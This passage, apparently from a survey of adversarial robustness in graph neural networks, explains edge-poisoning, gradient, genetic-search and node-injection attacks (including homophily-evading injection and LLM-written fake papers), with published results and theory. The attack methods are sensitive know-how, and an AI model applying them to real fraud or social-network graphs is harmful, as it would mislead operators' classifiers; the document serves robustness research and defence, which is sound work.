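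Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, and the damage came mostly through the weights the model learned from the poisoned graph. Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, so an operator who had trained the model before the attack would hardly have noticed it. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only 52% accuracy on the clean graph.

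About 80% of Metattack's changes added an edge, and most of the added edges joined papers of different classes. This pattern doesn't explain the damage, because a baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") raised the error rate on Cora-ML only to 18.0%. DICE uses the true label of every node to remove random edges within classes and add random edges between them. Zügner and Günnemann did not determine what made Metattack's edges so harmful.

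Metattack needs the training labels and, for full effect, the whole graph, but not the victim's weights or architecture. With access to only 30% of the nodes and a budget of 10%, it raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when it had access to the whole graph.

### Projected gradient descent on edges

Metattack changes edges one at a time, so an early choice can turn out badly after later changes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead adjust all possible changes together and decide only at the end which ones to make. Their main attack is an evasion attack on a GCN with fixed weights. It assigns each pair of nodes a number $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker flips the edge and 0 if not. To make the loss differentiable, the attack lets $s_i$ take any value between 0 and 1.

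1. Take a gradient step that raises the loss: $a=s+\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(s)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Project back onto the budget $\Delta$. If the values, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, add up to more than $\Delta$, subtract the same amount $\mu$ from every entry of $a$ before clipping, with $\mu$ just large enough to bring the sum down to $\Delta$.
3. Repeat both steps. Xu and colleagues did so 200 times.
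4. Treat each $s_i$ as the probability of flipping that edge and draw 20 random sets of flips. Of the sets within the budget, keep the one that causes the most errors.

Suppose the budget is one edge and a gradient step has produced the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, whose sum of 1.7 exceeds the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.25$ from each and replacing the negative result with zero gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1. The projection has set the weakest candidate to zero and kept the other two for the next round.

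With 5% of the edges changed, this attack raised the error rate of the fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy attack on the same model reached 25.2% and 34.6%, so adjusting the edges together added about three points to the error rate on Cora and one and a half on Citeseer. Metattack works mainly through retraining and, as expected, reached only 22.7% and 31.2% on the fixed model.

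Xu and colleagues also built a version of their attack for models that retrain. It alternates between updating the edges and the weights. It did slightly better than Metattack on Cora (30.8% against 29.6%) and slightly worse on Citeseer (37.5% against 39.7%). They caution that the weights in this comparison may not be fully trained, which would itself add errors.

### Larger graphs and a better loss

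Both methods store a number for every pair of nodes, which limited Metattack to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit with an attack called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). It follows the procedure of Xu and colleagues but processes only a random block of node pairs at a time, for example a million. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs that still have a positive flip probability and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the block is still positive, it replaces the half with the lowest probabilities. Later it stops drawing new pairs, refines the ones it has, and samples the final edges from them.

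On a large graph, most pairs of nodes never enter the block, but the attack can still succeed because it does not need to find the best possible edges. On Cora-ML, where both methods fit in memory, PR-BCD with a budget of 10% reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for the full version.

Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier global attacks wasted much of their budget because of the loss they maximised. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. In a task with two classes, pushing an already misclassified node from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.01$ raises the loss by 2.3 but creates no new error. Pushing another node from $p=0.55$ to $p=0.45$ creates an error but raises the loss by only 0.2. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the first change. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw the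 loss rise while accuracy stayed the same.

PR-BCD instead maximises

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before the softmax and $y$ is the correct class. This function is steepest at the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides. In the same example, the useless change now raises the loss by 0.02 and the useful one by 0.40.

Geisler and colleagues also tested a loss that ignores misclassified nodes entirely. It worked well in a greedy attack, where a flipped edge stays flipped, but barely improved on cross-entropy in projected gradient descent. One reason they suggest is that once a node is misclassified, the loss no longer maintains the edge changes that caused the error, so the next projection can shrink them and the node becomes correctly classified again. The tanh loss prevents this by continuing to push a node a little way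 past the decision boundary. On common datasets, the better losses could double the strength of an attack.

The largest graph on which they attacked overall accuracy was Products, which has 2.4 million nodes. Changing about 2% of its edges, or more than a million, brought accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges. Dai and colleagues' Finance graph is almost as large, but they deleted only one edge per target.

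A single-node version of PR-BCD attacked PPRGo, a GNN built for very large graphs, on a citation graph of 111 million papers. The attacker could change a quarter as many links as the target had, and succeeded on about 90% of targets. Geisler and colleagues assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the graph, the model and the labels. Nodes in the large graphs were easier to attack than those in the small ones, which suggests that results from small citation networks don't exaggerate the problem, at least for an attacker with that knowledge.

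Other researchers have since built on PR-BCD. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* uses it to test a defence on a graph of 169,000 papers, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends it from evasion to poisoning.

### Better meta-gradients

Cross-entropy also wastes budget in Metattack. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, AAAI 2026) analyses how strongly each node influences the choice of edges. If $q$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the node's pseudo-label, the influence under cross-entropy is proportional to $1-q$, so it is greatest for nodes that the model already misclassifies with high confidence. An earlier attack, GraD, maximises $-q$ instead of $-\log q$, which makes the influence proportional to $q(1-q)$. This peaks at $q=0.5$ and approaches zero for nodes that the model classifies with high confidence, whether correctly or not.

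Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, concentrates on uncertain nodes as well, but with a stronger signal. It uses two surrogates. A "teacher", initially trained on the clean graph, gives each class $c$ a probability $p_c$, and a "student" trained on the poisoned graph gives it a probability $q_c$. The attack maximises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over the unlabelled nodes:

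$$\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

MetaDist replaces Metattack's pseudo-labels, which omit the surrogate's uncertainty, with the teacher's probabilities. Metattack also fixes its pseudo-labels at the start, even though the graph keeps changing. In MetaDist, the teacher takes one small training step after each change to the graph, using the student's gradient. Training the teacher fully on the poisoned graph would make it the same as the student, leaving no difference between them to maximise.

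| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| DICE | 82.4% | 71.6% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Projected gradient (cross-entropy) | 83.7% | 72.4% | 93.2% | 85.7% |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

*Accuracy of a GCN retrained after changes to 5% of the edges, from Peng and Xu.*

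MetaDist lowered accuracy on Cora by 15.5 percentage points, roughly twice Metattack's 7.5, and on Citeseer it did more than three times as much damage as Metattack. Most of the improvement came from the loss function. With the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same weakness as cross-entropy, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 75.0%, about the same as under Metattack. With a teacher that never changed, it was 68.4%. The attack was less effective against a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. That model's accuracy on Cora fell from 84.4% to 78.6%.

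The projected gradient attack did great damage to a fixed GCN but almost none after retraining. The weight-swapping experiment showed the reverse, as Metattack's changes barely affected a model that had trained on clean data. To assess a model's robustness, an operator therefore first has to determine whether an attacker could reach the graph before training, after it, or both.

### EvA: searching without gradients

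Even a well-chosen loss is a stand-in for accuracy, and a gradient judges each edge as if no other edge were about to change. Two flips that each raise the loss can lower it when the attacker makes both. *EvA*, by Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoids both problems with a genetic algorithm. The attack, also called EvA, numbers every possible pair of nodes and stores each candidate attack as a list of the pairs to flip. It starts with 1,024 random lists, each as long as the budget allows, and improves them over 500 rounds:

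1. **Fitness:** apply each list to the graph, run the victim model, and measure its accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower is better.
2. **Selection:** carry the best lists over to the next round. To choose each parent for new lists, draw two candidates at random and take the better one.
3. **Crossover:** cut two parents at the same places and join alternating pieces. Cutting (12, 40, 7, 93) and (5, 88, 61, 30) in the middle can give (12, 40, 61, 30). EvA makes 30 such cuts.
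4. **Mutation:** replace each entry with a new pair with a probability of 1%. One end of the new pair must be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.

Crossover lets a set of edges that work well together pass intact into a new list. The lists also save memory because their length depends on the budget, not on the number of possible edges. For large graphs, EvA divides the attacked nodes into groups and attacks one group at a time, each with its share of the budget.

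Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran their main experiments in the inductive setting to rule out a model that merely memorizes the clean graph. They set the attack budget as a percentage of the edges that touch attacked nodes, so a 5% budget allows fewer changes than 5% of all edges would. On average, their attack, EvA, lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. The table gives results for a GCN on Cora-ML, which had an accuracy of 81.1% before the attack. The table also includes a version of the genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues used as a baseline in 2018.

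| Attack | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| Genetic algorithm of Dai and colleagues | 80.7% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| The same, with aimed mutation | 78.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| The same, with accuracy as fitness | 75.1% | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| EvA (both changes) | 74.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% |

*Accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after each attack, from EvA.*

Most of EvA's improvement over the older genetic algorithm comes from using accuracy as the measure of fitness, where the older algorithm used a likelihood-based loss similar to cross-entropy. Aimed mutation added little at small budgets but six points at a 10% budget. EvA did almost as well with PR-BCD's tanh loss, so the choice of objective doesn't explain its lead over PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima. Giving PR-BCD larger blocks or more steps hardly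 helped, whereas EvA kept improving with a larger population.

On the graph of 169,000 papers, dividing the nodes into groups made the biggest difference. With a 5% budget, EvA reduced accuracy to 65.2% without the division and to 51.6% with it. With a 1% budget, EvA without the division did slightly worse than PR-BCD. PR-BCD also improved considerably when it attacked one group at a time, but it was still less effective than EvA.

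EvA's lead over PR-BCD was smaller than the 11-point average in some experiments. On two networks of Amazon products, it was between one and five points. In the transductive setting, with a budget of 20%, the three attacks that Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to between 56.1% and 57.4%. The lead is therefore largest in the inductive experiments on citation networks.

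Even so, EvA shows that a model can look much more robust than it is when tested only with gradient attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a GCN on graphs that PR-BCD had attacked, which is a common defence. With a 10% budget, PR-BCD reduced this model's accuracy to 64.1% and EvA reduced it to 49.1%. The defence did help, since an ordinary GCN fell to 42.0% under EvA, but the gradient attack overstated the remaining accuracy by 15 points. Any attack, including EvA, gives only an upper limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, because a better search might lower it further. Geisler and colleagues' defence, which replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median, was more robust. EvA needed a budget of about 20% to bring its accuracy below that of a network that ignores edges, compared with about 5% for many other models. EvA can also be used for goals that have no useful gradient,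 such as reducing the number of nodes with a robustness certificate.

EvA works without the model's weights, but it needs about half a million evaluations of the victim model and the true labels of the attacked nodes. Few outsiders could get these, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations can be unrealistic. EvA is therefore mainly useful for testing one's own model.

EvA is also less suited to attacking a single node. Accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, which doesn't distinguish an attempt that nearly worked from one that came nowhere close, so EvA uses the tanh loss instead. PR-BCD did better than EvA when the attacks could change only one edge, but with up to ten changes on Cora-ML, EvA failed on two nodes and PR-BCD on 16.

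In one experiment on the graph of 169,000 papers, the attacker controlled only 1,000 random nodes and targeted 1,500 others. This is like buying 1,000 accounts on a social network to influence how the operator classifies other accounts. With a 1% budget, EvA reduced accuracy on the targeted nodes to 59.3%, compared with 64.9% for PR-BCD. With a 5% budget, the difference was small: accuracy fell to 53.9% with EvA and 54.7% with PR-BCD.

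Other kinds of attack also use evolutionary search. *SOPA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the two-level poisoning problem, and *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) uses it to choose the links and contents of new nodes that an attacker adds to a graph.

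## Experiments with added nodes and limited knowledge

Most of the attacks described so far can add or remove a link between any two nodes, including nodes that belong to other people. Few real attackers could do this. A fraudster can't end a friendship between two strangers, and a researcher can't insert a citation into someone else's published paper. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) call such changes theoretically possible but practically difficult, because they require control over the nodes in question. It is much easier to open a new account, publish a new paper or send extra traffic across a computer network. Some researchers have therefore studied attackers who can only add nodes, and others have studied attackers who control a few existing nodes and know little about the model.

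### What an attacker gains by adding nodes

In node injection, the attacker chooses both the features and the links of the new nodes. The attacked graph has the matrices

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}A & B\\ B^\top & C\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat X=\begin{pmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{new}}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $B$ holds the links between old and new nodes and $C$ the links among the new ones. The budget usually limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges each may have. Feature values must stay between the lowest and highest in the original data.

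An attacker who adds a node can choose its features, which is not possible when linking two existing nodes. In the toy model from the first section, flipping a label took four edges to nodes at −1 but only two to nodes at −3. An attacker who can add nodes can create the ones at −3. The usual limit applies to each feature separately, so a new node can also combine extreme values that never occur together in a real one.

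In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Yongqiang Chen and colleagues prove that for a linear model like Nettack's surrogate, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on existing nodes, with an equal or smaller budget. Where an ordinary attacker would add an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the injecting attacker adds a node $w$ linked to both, gives it features that have the same effect on $u$'s prediction, and then adjusts those features to do more harm. However, the budgets are measured differently, and a new node with two edges counts the same as one new edge. In the experiments on Cora, the attacker could add 60 nodes with up to 20 edges each, which increases the number of nodes by 2.2% and the number of edges by up to 23%.

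Early injection attacks used less of this freedom. NIPA, from *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), poisons the training graph with fake nodes. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses their links and labels, but every fake node gets the average features of the real nodes. In the 2020 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, entrants attacked a large academic graph by adding nodes. Because the contest was transductive, a defender could memorise the clean graph, so Zheng and colleagues made their benchmark inductive.

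TDGIA, from 2021, uses a rule of thumb to find structurally weak places in the graph, then optimises the new nodes' features on a surrogate model. G-NIA, from the same year, adds a single node. According to *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), a trained generator produces that node, so the attacker does not have to repeat the optimisation for every target.

### Homophily gives injected nodes away

The features that do the most damage tend to be unlike the target's. Yongqiang Chen and colleagues prove that in their two-edge construction, no gradient step on the new node's features makes them more similar to the target's. The attack therefore damages the graph's homophily, which they measure with features because the attacker doesn't have all the labels:

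$$h_u=\cos\Big(X_u,\;\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big).$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $d$ is the degree. A defender can exploit the damage by cutting edges between nodes with dissimilar features, much as Wu and colleagues did against Nettack. If features reveal the labels perfectly, which is a strong assumption, this pruning makes node injection no more harmful than the edge attack it replaced.

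An attacker who expects pruning can add a reward for homophily to the loss and maximise

$$\mathcal L(\hat G)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\text{new}}}h_w,$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is the set of new nodes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. For example, take a target with features (1, 0) and a model whose score for the wrong class is the second feature minus the first. A new node at (−1, 1) contributes 2 to that score, but its cosine similarity to the target is −0.71, so a filter that cuts edges below 0.1 removes it. A node at (0.2, 1) contributes only 0.8, but its similarity is 0.20 and its edge survives.

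| Dataset | Pruning, no attack | Pruning, TDGIA | Pruning, TDGIA with homophily term | Combined defences, no attack | Combined defences, TDGIA | Combined defences, TDGIA with homophily term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Computer products | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
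| 169,000 papers | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 63.6% |

*Accuracy of the best model in each group, from Yongqiang Chen and colleagues.*

Pruning removed almost all of TDGIA's effect on the two small citation networks, and adding the homophily term restored it. Models that combined several defences, such as normalising each layer's values and training on attacked graphs, lost much less accuracy. On average over all the models tested on Cora, the term lowered accuracy by only a further 1.6 points for TDGIA and by at most 6.3 points for any attack.

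The homophily term also has a drawback, because it weakens the attack on models that have no defence. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* tries to avoid this by using the target's existing connections to choose the new edges, and by querying the victim model instead of training a surrogate.

### Injected text has to be readable

These attacks insert numbers into a feature matrix, but the features of a citation network come from text. A real attacker would have to write a paper that produces the right numbers. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this requirement weakens evasion attacks on GCNs.

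The attacks first computed the most harmful features, then used a program to turn them back into text. The defender's features came from GTR, a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers. Injecting the computed features directly reduced accuracy on Cora from 87.2% to 31.1%. After conversion to text, the best attack reduced accuracy only to 65.8%, and the text was incoherent. Most of the computed features did not correspond to anything a person might write, and their average cosine similarity to the features of the recovered text was 0.14. The homophily term pulled the computed features towards those of real papers, which raised the similarity to 0.67.

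By contrast, asking GPT-3.5 to write misleading papers produced readable text but a weak attack, and accuracy on Cora never fell below 80%. Some prompts asked for a paper that mixed several subjects, or one on an unrelated subject such as sports.

The most successful method, WTGIA, uses simpler features that record which of 500 words occur in a text. The attack selects the words, and a language model generates a text that includes them and avoids the rest of the list. With text generated by Llama 3 8B, accuracy on Cora fell from 86.5% to about 48%.

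Similarity filters do little to restrict the choice of words. If the target contains $k$ words from the list, the new text may use $m$ of them, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above $c$, then up to $m-c\sqrt{mk}$ of the words in the new text, rounded down, can come from other subjects. With $k=m=25$ and $c=0.1$, that is 22 of the 25 words. The need for readable text is a tighter limit, because the language models left out more of the required words as their number grew. The attack on Cora and Citeseer was strongest at about 50 words. Newer language models could probably fit in more of the required words.

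Even an attacker who wrote better text would not know how the defender converts text into features. When the defender used GTR instead of the word list, the same WTGIA texts reduced accuracy only from 87.2% to about 78%. A defender can also have a language model classify each paper from its own text, which makes injected neighbours irrelevant. Lei and colleagues found that this gave 89.8% accuracy on a sample from Pubmed, slightly above the GCN's result on the clean graph. On Cora it gave only 67.9%, so a defender who ignored the links there would lose a lot of accuracy.

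### Altering a few ordinary nodes

An attacker may also control some existing accounts, but probably not the most prominent ones. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) gives the example of celebrity accounts, which are difficult to hack. In the paper, the attacker can alter the features of 1% of the nodes, chosen from outside the 10% or 30% with the most links. The attacker has no access to the model's parameters or predictions, but has the graph and can estimate from its links alone which nodes are worth altering.

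The estimate comes from random walks. Imagine a walker who, at each step, either stays put or moves to one of the current node's neighbours, with equal probability for every option. Let $M$ be the matrix of these one-step probabilities. In a GCN with $L$ layers and plain averaging, the effect of node $i$'s features on node $j$'s output is, on average, proportional to $[M^L]_{ji}$, the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. This assumes that all paths through the network's non-linear functions are equally likely to be active. Under a further assumption about how labels and errors are distributed, the expected increase in the loss from altering node $i$ is proportional to

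$$I_i=\sum_j\,[M^L]_{ji}.$$

For three nodes in a row and one layer, the middle node scores $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac12=\tfrac43$ and each end node scores $\tfrac12+\tfrac13=\tfrac56$.

Altering more of the highest-scoring nodes kept raising the loss, but accuracy soon stopped falling. Many of these nodes influence the same targets, and a target can only be misclassified once. Ma, Ding and Mei therefore select one node at a time. After each selection, they discount the targets that are probably already misclassified and exclude the selected node's direct neighbours.

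With the best-connected 10% of nodes off limits, this method reduced a two-layer GCN's accuracy on Cora from 85.6% to 78.5%. Altering random nodes reduced it to 81.3%, and altering the permitted nodes with the most links reduced it to 78.2%, so the random-walk theory brought no advantage over counting links. The method did much better against a seven-layer version of JK-Net, another GNN, reducing accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7%, while the best simple rule reduced it to 60.5%. This is probably because more layers let each altered node influence more of the graph.

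The attacker must also know which features to change and in which direction. Individual features in these datasets have no clear meaning, so Ma, Ding and Mei used the victim model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, in place of domain knowledge. Because the attack used these gradients, only its choice of nodes was black-box.

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replace the rules of thumb with a model of how influence spreads through a social network. If $S$ is the set of altered nodes, the model misclassifies node $j$ when

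$$\sum_{i\in S}[M^L]_{ji}>\theta_j.$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the node's original lead for the correct class divided by the strength of the feature change. The attacker can't observe the thresholds, so it assumes they follow a simple distribution, such as a normal one. Under this assumption, each additional altered node adds fewer expected errors, so it is reasonable to choose the nodes greedily. *GAIM* (2024) also restricts the attack to a few nodes with few links, but it optimises the feature changes as well as the choice of nodes.

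### PEANUT: one query and no gradients

PEANUT, which Kohli and Sikdar published in March 2026, needs no surrogate model, training or gradients. The attacker queries the model once, receives its output for every node, and computes the links of the new nodes directly. By default, the new nodes' features are all zeros, but the nodes still do harm because they carry data between real nodes that were not connected.

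In a linear model like Nettack's surrogate, with output $Z=S^2XW$, adding such nodes changes the real nodes' output by

$$S_vS_v^\top XW,$$

where $S_v$ holds the weights of the new edges. For a fixed sum of squared weights, the change is largest when the weights follow the dominant eigenvector of $(XW)(XW)^\top$. This eigenvector gives large weights to nodes whose scores are large and point in a similar direction. The attacker doesn't have $XW$, so PEANUT uses $ZZ^\top$ instead and sets negative weights to zero. The substitution has no guarantee of being optimal, and a large change in the output need not change any label.

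| Dataset | New edges | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes | 10% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | PEANUT | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 |
| Cora | Random | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| Citeseer | PEANUT | 0.2 | 8.9 | 30.3 |
| Citeseer | Random | 0.3 | 6.4 | 23.9 |
| Pubmed | PEANUT | 6.3 | 35.5 | 42.1 |
| Pubmed | Random | 7.9 | 29.4 | 38.5 |

*Percentage points of accuracy lost by a linear GNN, from Kohli and Sikdar.*

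Random edge weights did most of the damage that deliberately chosen weights did, and slightly more when the attacker added only 1% of nodes. The main weakness is therefore that the model accepts edges of any weight, which many software libraries allow. A friendship or citation normally either exists or doesn't, so an operator could reject edges with fractional weights.

When 5% new nodes with all-zero features were added to Cora, GraphSAGE lost only 3.1 points, apparently because it divides by the total edge weight. It lost 54.5 points when the new nodes had random features. Removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features limited the linear model's drop to between 0.4 and 7.1 points, depending on the threshold for removal.

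Kohli and Sikdar also attacked models that predict a number or a class for a whole graph. This attack requires access to the node representations before the model pools them, which an outside user would rarely have. In graph regression, adding five nodes roughly doubled the prediction error on ESOL, a dataset of molecules, from 0.42 to 0.86. However, the average ESOL molecule has only 13 atoms, and an added atom with fractional bonds and no properties has no chemical meaning. In graph classification, accuracy generally fell, but on two of the six datasets, adding more nodes did not always reduce it further.

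Traffic forecasting is a better fit because road networks use weighted edges. PEANUT increased the forecasting error on all three traffic datasets, but on the largest dataset, random edges increased it more than twice as much.

### Assumptions that remain unrealistic

Zheng and colleagues' rules for black-box attacks still let the attacker see every node and edge, and all labels outside the test set. The text-injection experiments assume the same access, though outsiders rarely have it.

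Injection also works only if the new links take effect. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) connects each new node to the target before considering any other link. That link may need the target's consent, as a friend request does. A new paper can cite an old one without permission, but this affects the old paper's classification only if the model passes information along citations in both directions, as a GCN does, rather than only from cited papers to the papers that cite them.

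An attack that adds few nodes can still add many links per target. In one targeted experiment on the graph of 169,000 papers, Yongqiang Chen and colleagues added only 120 nodes, an increase of 0.07%. Each new node could have 100 links, enough to give each of the 800 targets 15. The average paper in that graph has about 14 links.

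## What theory explains and what can be proved

A short calculation accounts for much of what the experiments found. Suppose a node and its neighbours together make up $n$ nodes with an average value of $m$. A new neighbour with value $x$ moves that average by

$$\frac{x-m}{n+1}.$$

Well-connected nodes are harder to attack because their averages have a larger denominator. The same change in the numerator moves the average ten times as far for a node with three neighbours as for one with 48. Attackers choose the edges that change the numerator most, so the best new neighbour is the one least like the existing group.

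If a node has $n$ neighbours whose values average $m$, deleting a neighbour with value $x$ changes the average by $(m-x)/(n-1)$. In a homophilous graph this change is usually small, because most neighbours have values close to the average. Attacks mostly add edges instead, because an attacker can choose from thousands of unlike nodes elsewhere in the graph, and connecting to one can move the average further.

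### Homophily, heterophily and degree

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, turn this reasoning into theorems for a simplified setting. Their GNN has two layers and no non-linear function. Every node's features indicate its class equally strongly. A fraction $h$ of each node's neighbours share its class, and the rest are split evenly among the other classes. The attacker changes one edge of a target node after training.

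In a homophilous graph, most edges join nodes of the same class. Changing such a graph raises the loss the attacker is trying to increase only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, by adding an edge between classes or removing one within a class. Not every such change raises the loss, because many edges between classes do no damage. Changing the target node's own edges does more harm than changing edges further away.

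Heterophilous graphs are more complicated. If the target has $d$ links and there are $C$ classes, with $d>C-2$, the result depends on whether the node at the other end of the edge has at least

$$\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

links. Below this threshold, only changes that increase heterophily harm the target, as before. Above it, and if $h$ is low enough, only changes that *reduce* heterophily do. With five classes and a target with ten links, the threshold is about 6.9. If the other node has 20 links, the reversal applies when fewer than 8.4% of neighbours share a node's class. The reason is that a two-layer model also takes in the other node's neighbours. A well-connected node of the target's own class brings in many neighbours from other classes, and these outweigh its own features.

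Zhu and colleagues checked the theorems by letting Nettack change one edge per target. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, every successful attack increased heterophily, and nearly all added an edge. On two less homophilous graphs, only 50% (a Facebook network) and 65% (a patent network) of successful attacks joined nodes with different true labels, but all of them joined nodes that the GCN had labelled differently. Almost all of these attacks used a node with one or two links and none used a node with more than five, so the experiment didn't test the predicted reversal.

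A third theorem shows that, in a homophilous graph, the same harmful edge increases the loss less if a layer gives a node's own features more weight than plain averaging does. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation of why GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate, withstood their attack better than a GCN.

An operator can also use degree when choosing which nodes to label. Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, noticed that nodes with many neighbours in the training set were more likely to be classified correctly. Instead of the usual random 10% of training nodes, they used either the best-connected nodes of each class or a set chosen so that every other node has some labelled neighbours. On the datasets from the Nettack paper, attackers often needed two to four times as many changes to reach the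 same success rate. Labelling more random nodes did not reliably give the same protection. The method only helps operators who can choose which nodes to label, and a bank that learns of fraud from customers' complaints has little control over that.

### Where to alter features

Nodes with few links are the easiest to mislead, but nodes with many links are the best places from which to mislead others. The separation principle of Mafi and colleagues makes this exact for attacks on features. It concerns a GCN with $L$ layers and no non-linear functions. With $S$ for the averaging matrix and $W$ for the product of all the weight matrices, the attacker solves

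$$\max_{\Delta X}\;\|S^L\,\Delta X\,W\|_2\quad\text{with}\quad\|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma.$$

The first expression measures how far the change $\Delta X$ can push the model's outputs in a single direction. The second is the sum of the squared feature changes, which must stay within the budget $\gamma$. The solution is

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;u\,w_1^\top,\qquad u_i=\sqrt{\tilde d_i\Big/\textstyle\sum_j\tilde d_j}.$$

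Every node's features move in the same direction $w_1$, which the weights amplify most, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's degree. The features of a node of degree 16 move twice as far as those of a node of degree 4. The two factors separate because $u$ depends only on the graph and $w_1$ only on the weights.

The proof expresses $\Delta X$ as a combination of the eigenvectors of $S$. Repeated averaging preserves the pattern $u$, whose eigenvalue is 1, and in a connected graph it shrinks every other pattern. An attacker therefore gains nothing by using any of the budget on other patterns.

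The theorem is correct for this simplified problem, but its assumptions are strong. The attacker can alter every node by any fractional amount, which on Cora would mean papers with fractional or negative word counts. The objective rewards large changes in the output, even when no label changes. Mafi and colleagues also argue that their solution gives an upper bound on the damage to a real GCN because the usual non-linear function never enlarges a difference, but this does not follow. For example, a network that computes $\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$ outputs $|x|$. Without the non-linear function it outputs $x-x=0$, so the simplified model predicts no damage from any change to $x$.

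The gap also appears in the experiments. On all four citation networks, an ordinary projected gradient attack damaged a GCN more than the closed-form solution did with the same budget.

| Dataset | Separation principle | Projected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Pubmed | 43.7 | 64.1 |

*Percentage points of accuracy lost by a GCN, from Mafi and colleagues.*

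Both factors matter. On Cora-ML, replacing $w_1$ with a random direction left accuracy at 85.4%, almost the same as without an attack. Keeping $w_1$ but spreading the changes randomly over the nodes lowered accuracy to 74.3%, and using both factors lowered it to 28.1%.

On three small heterophilous networks of web pages, the closed-form attack caused more errors on average than the gradient attacks. However, the gradient attacks' results varied widely over the five runs, and the GCN already misclassified between 38% and 60% of nodes before any attack. The paper also reports that the largest eigenvalue of $S$ on these networks is 2.2 to 2.3. Under the theorem, this eigenvalue is exactly 1 for every graph covered, so either the reported figure is wrong or the experiments used a different matrix.

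Mafi and colleagues derive a separate formula for attacks on a single node and compare it with Nettack. With five feature changes to the target on Cora, their attack succeeded on 23.0% of targets and took 5 milliseconds, while Nettack succeeded on 19.5% and took 352 milliseconds. Their attack may have succeeded more often because it uses the victim's own weights, while Nettack trains a surrogate and restricts which words it may add. A better search is an unlikely explanation, because Nettack already computes the exact effect of each feature on the simplified model, and both methods rank features by the same quantity when only the target's features can change.

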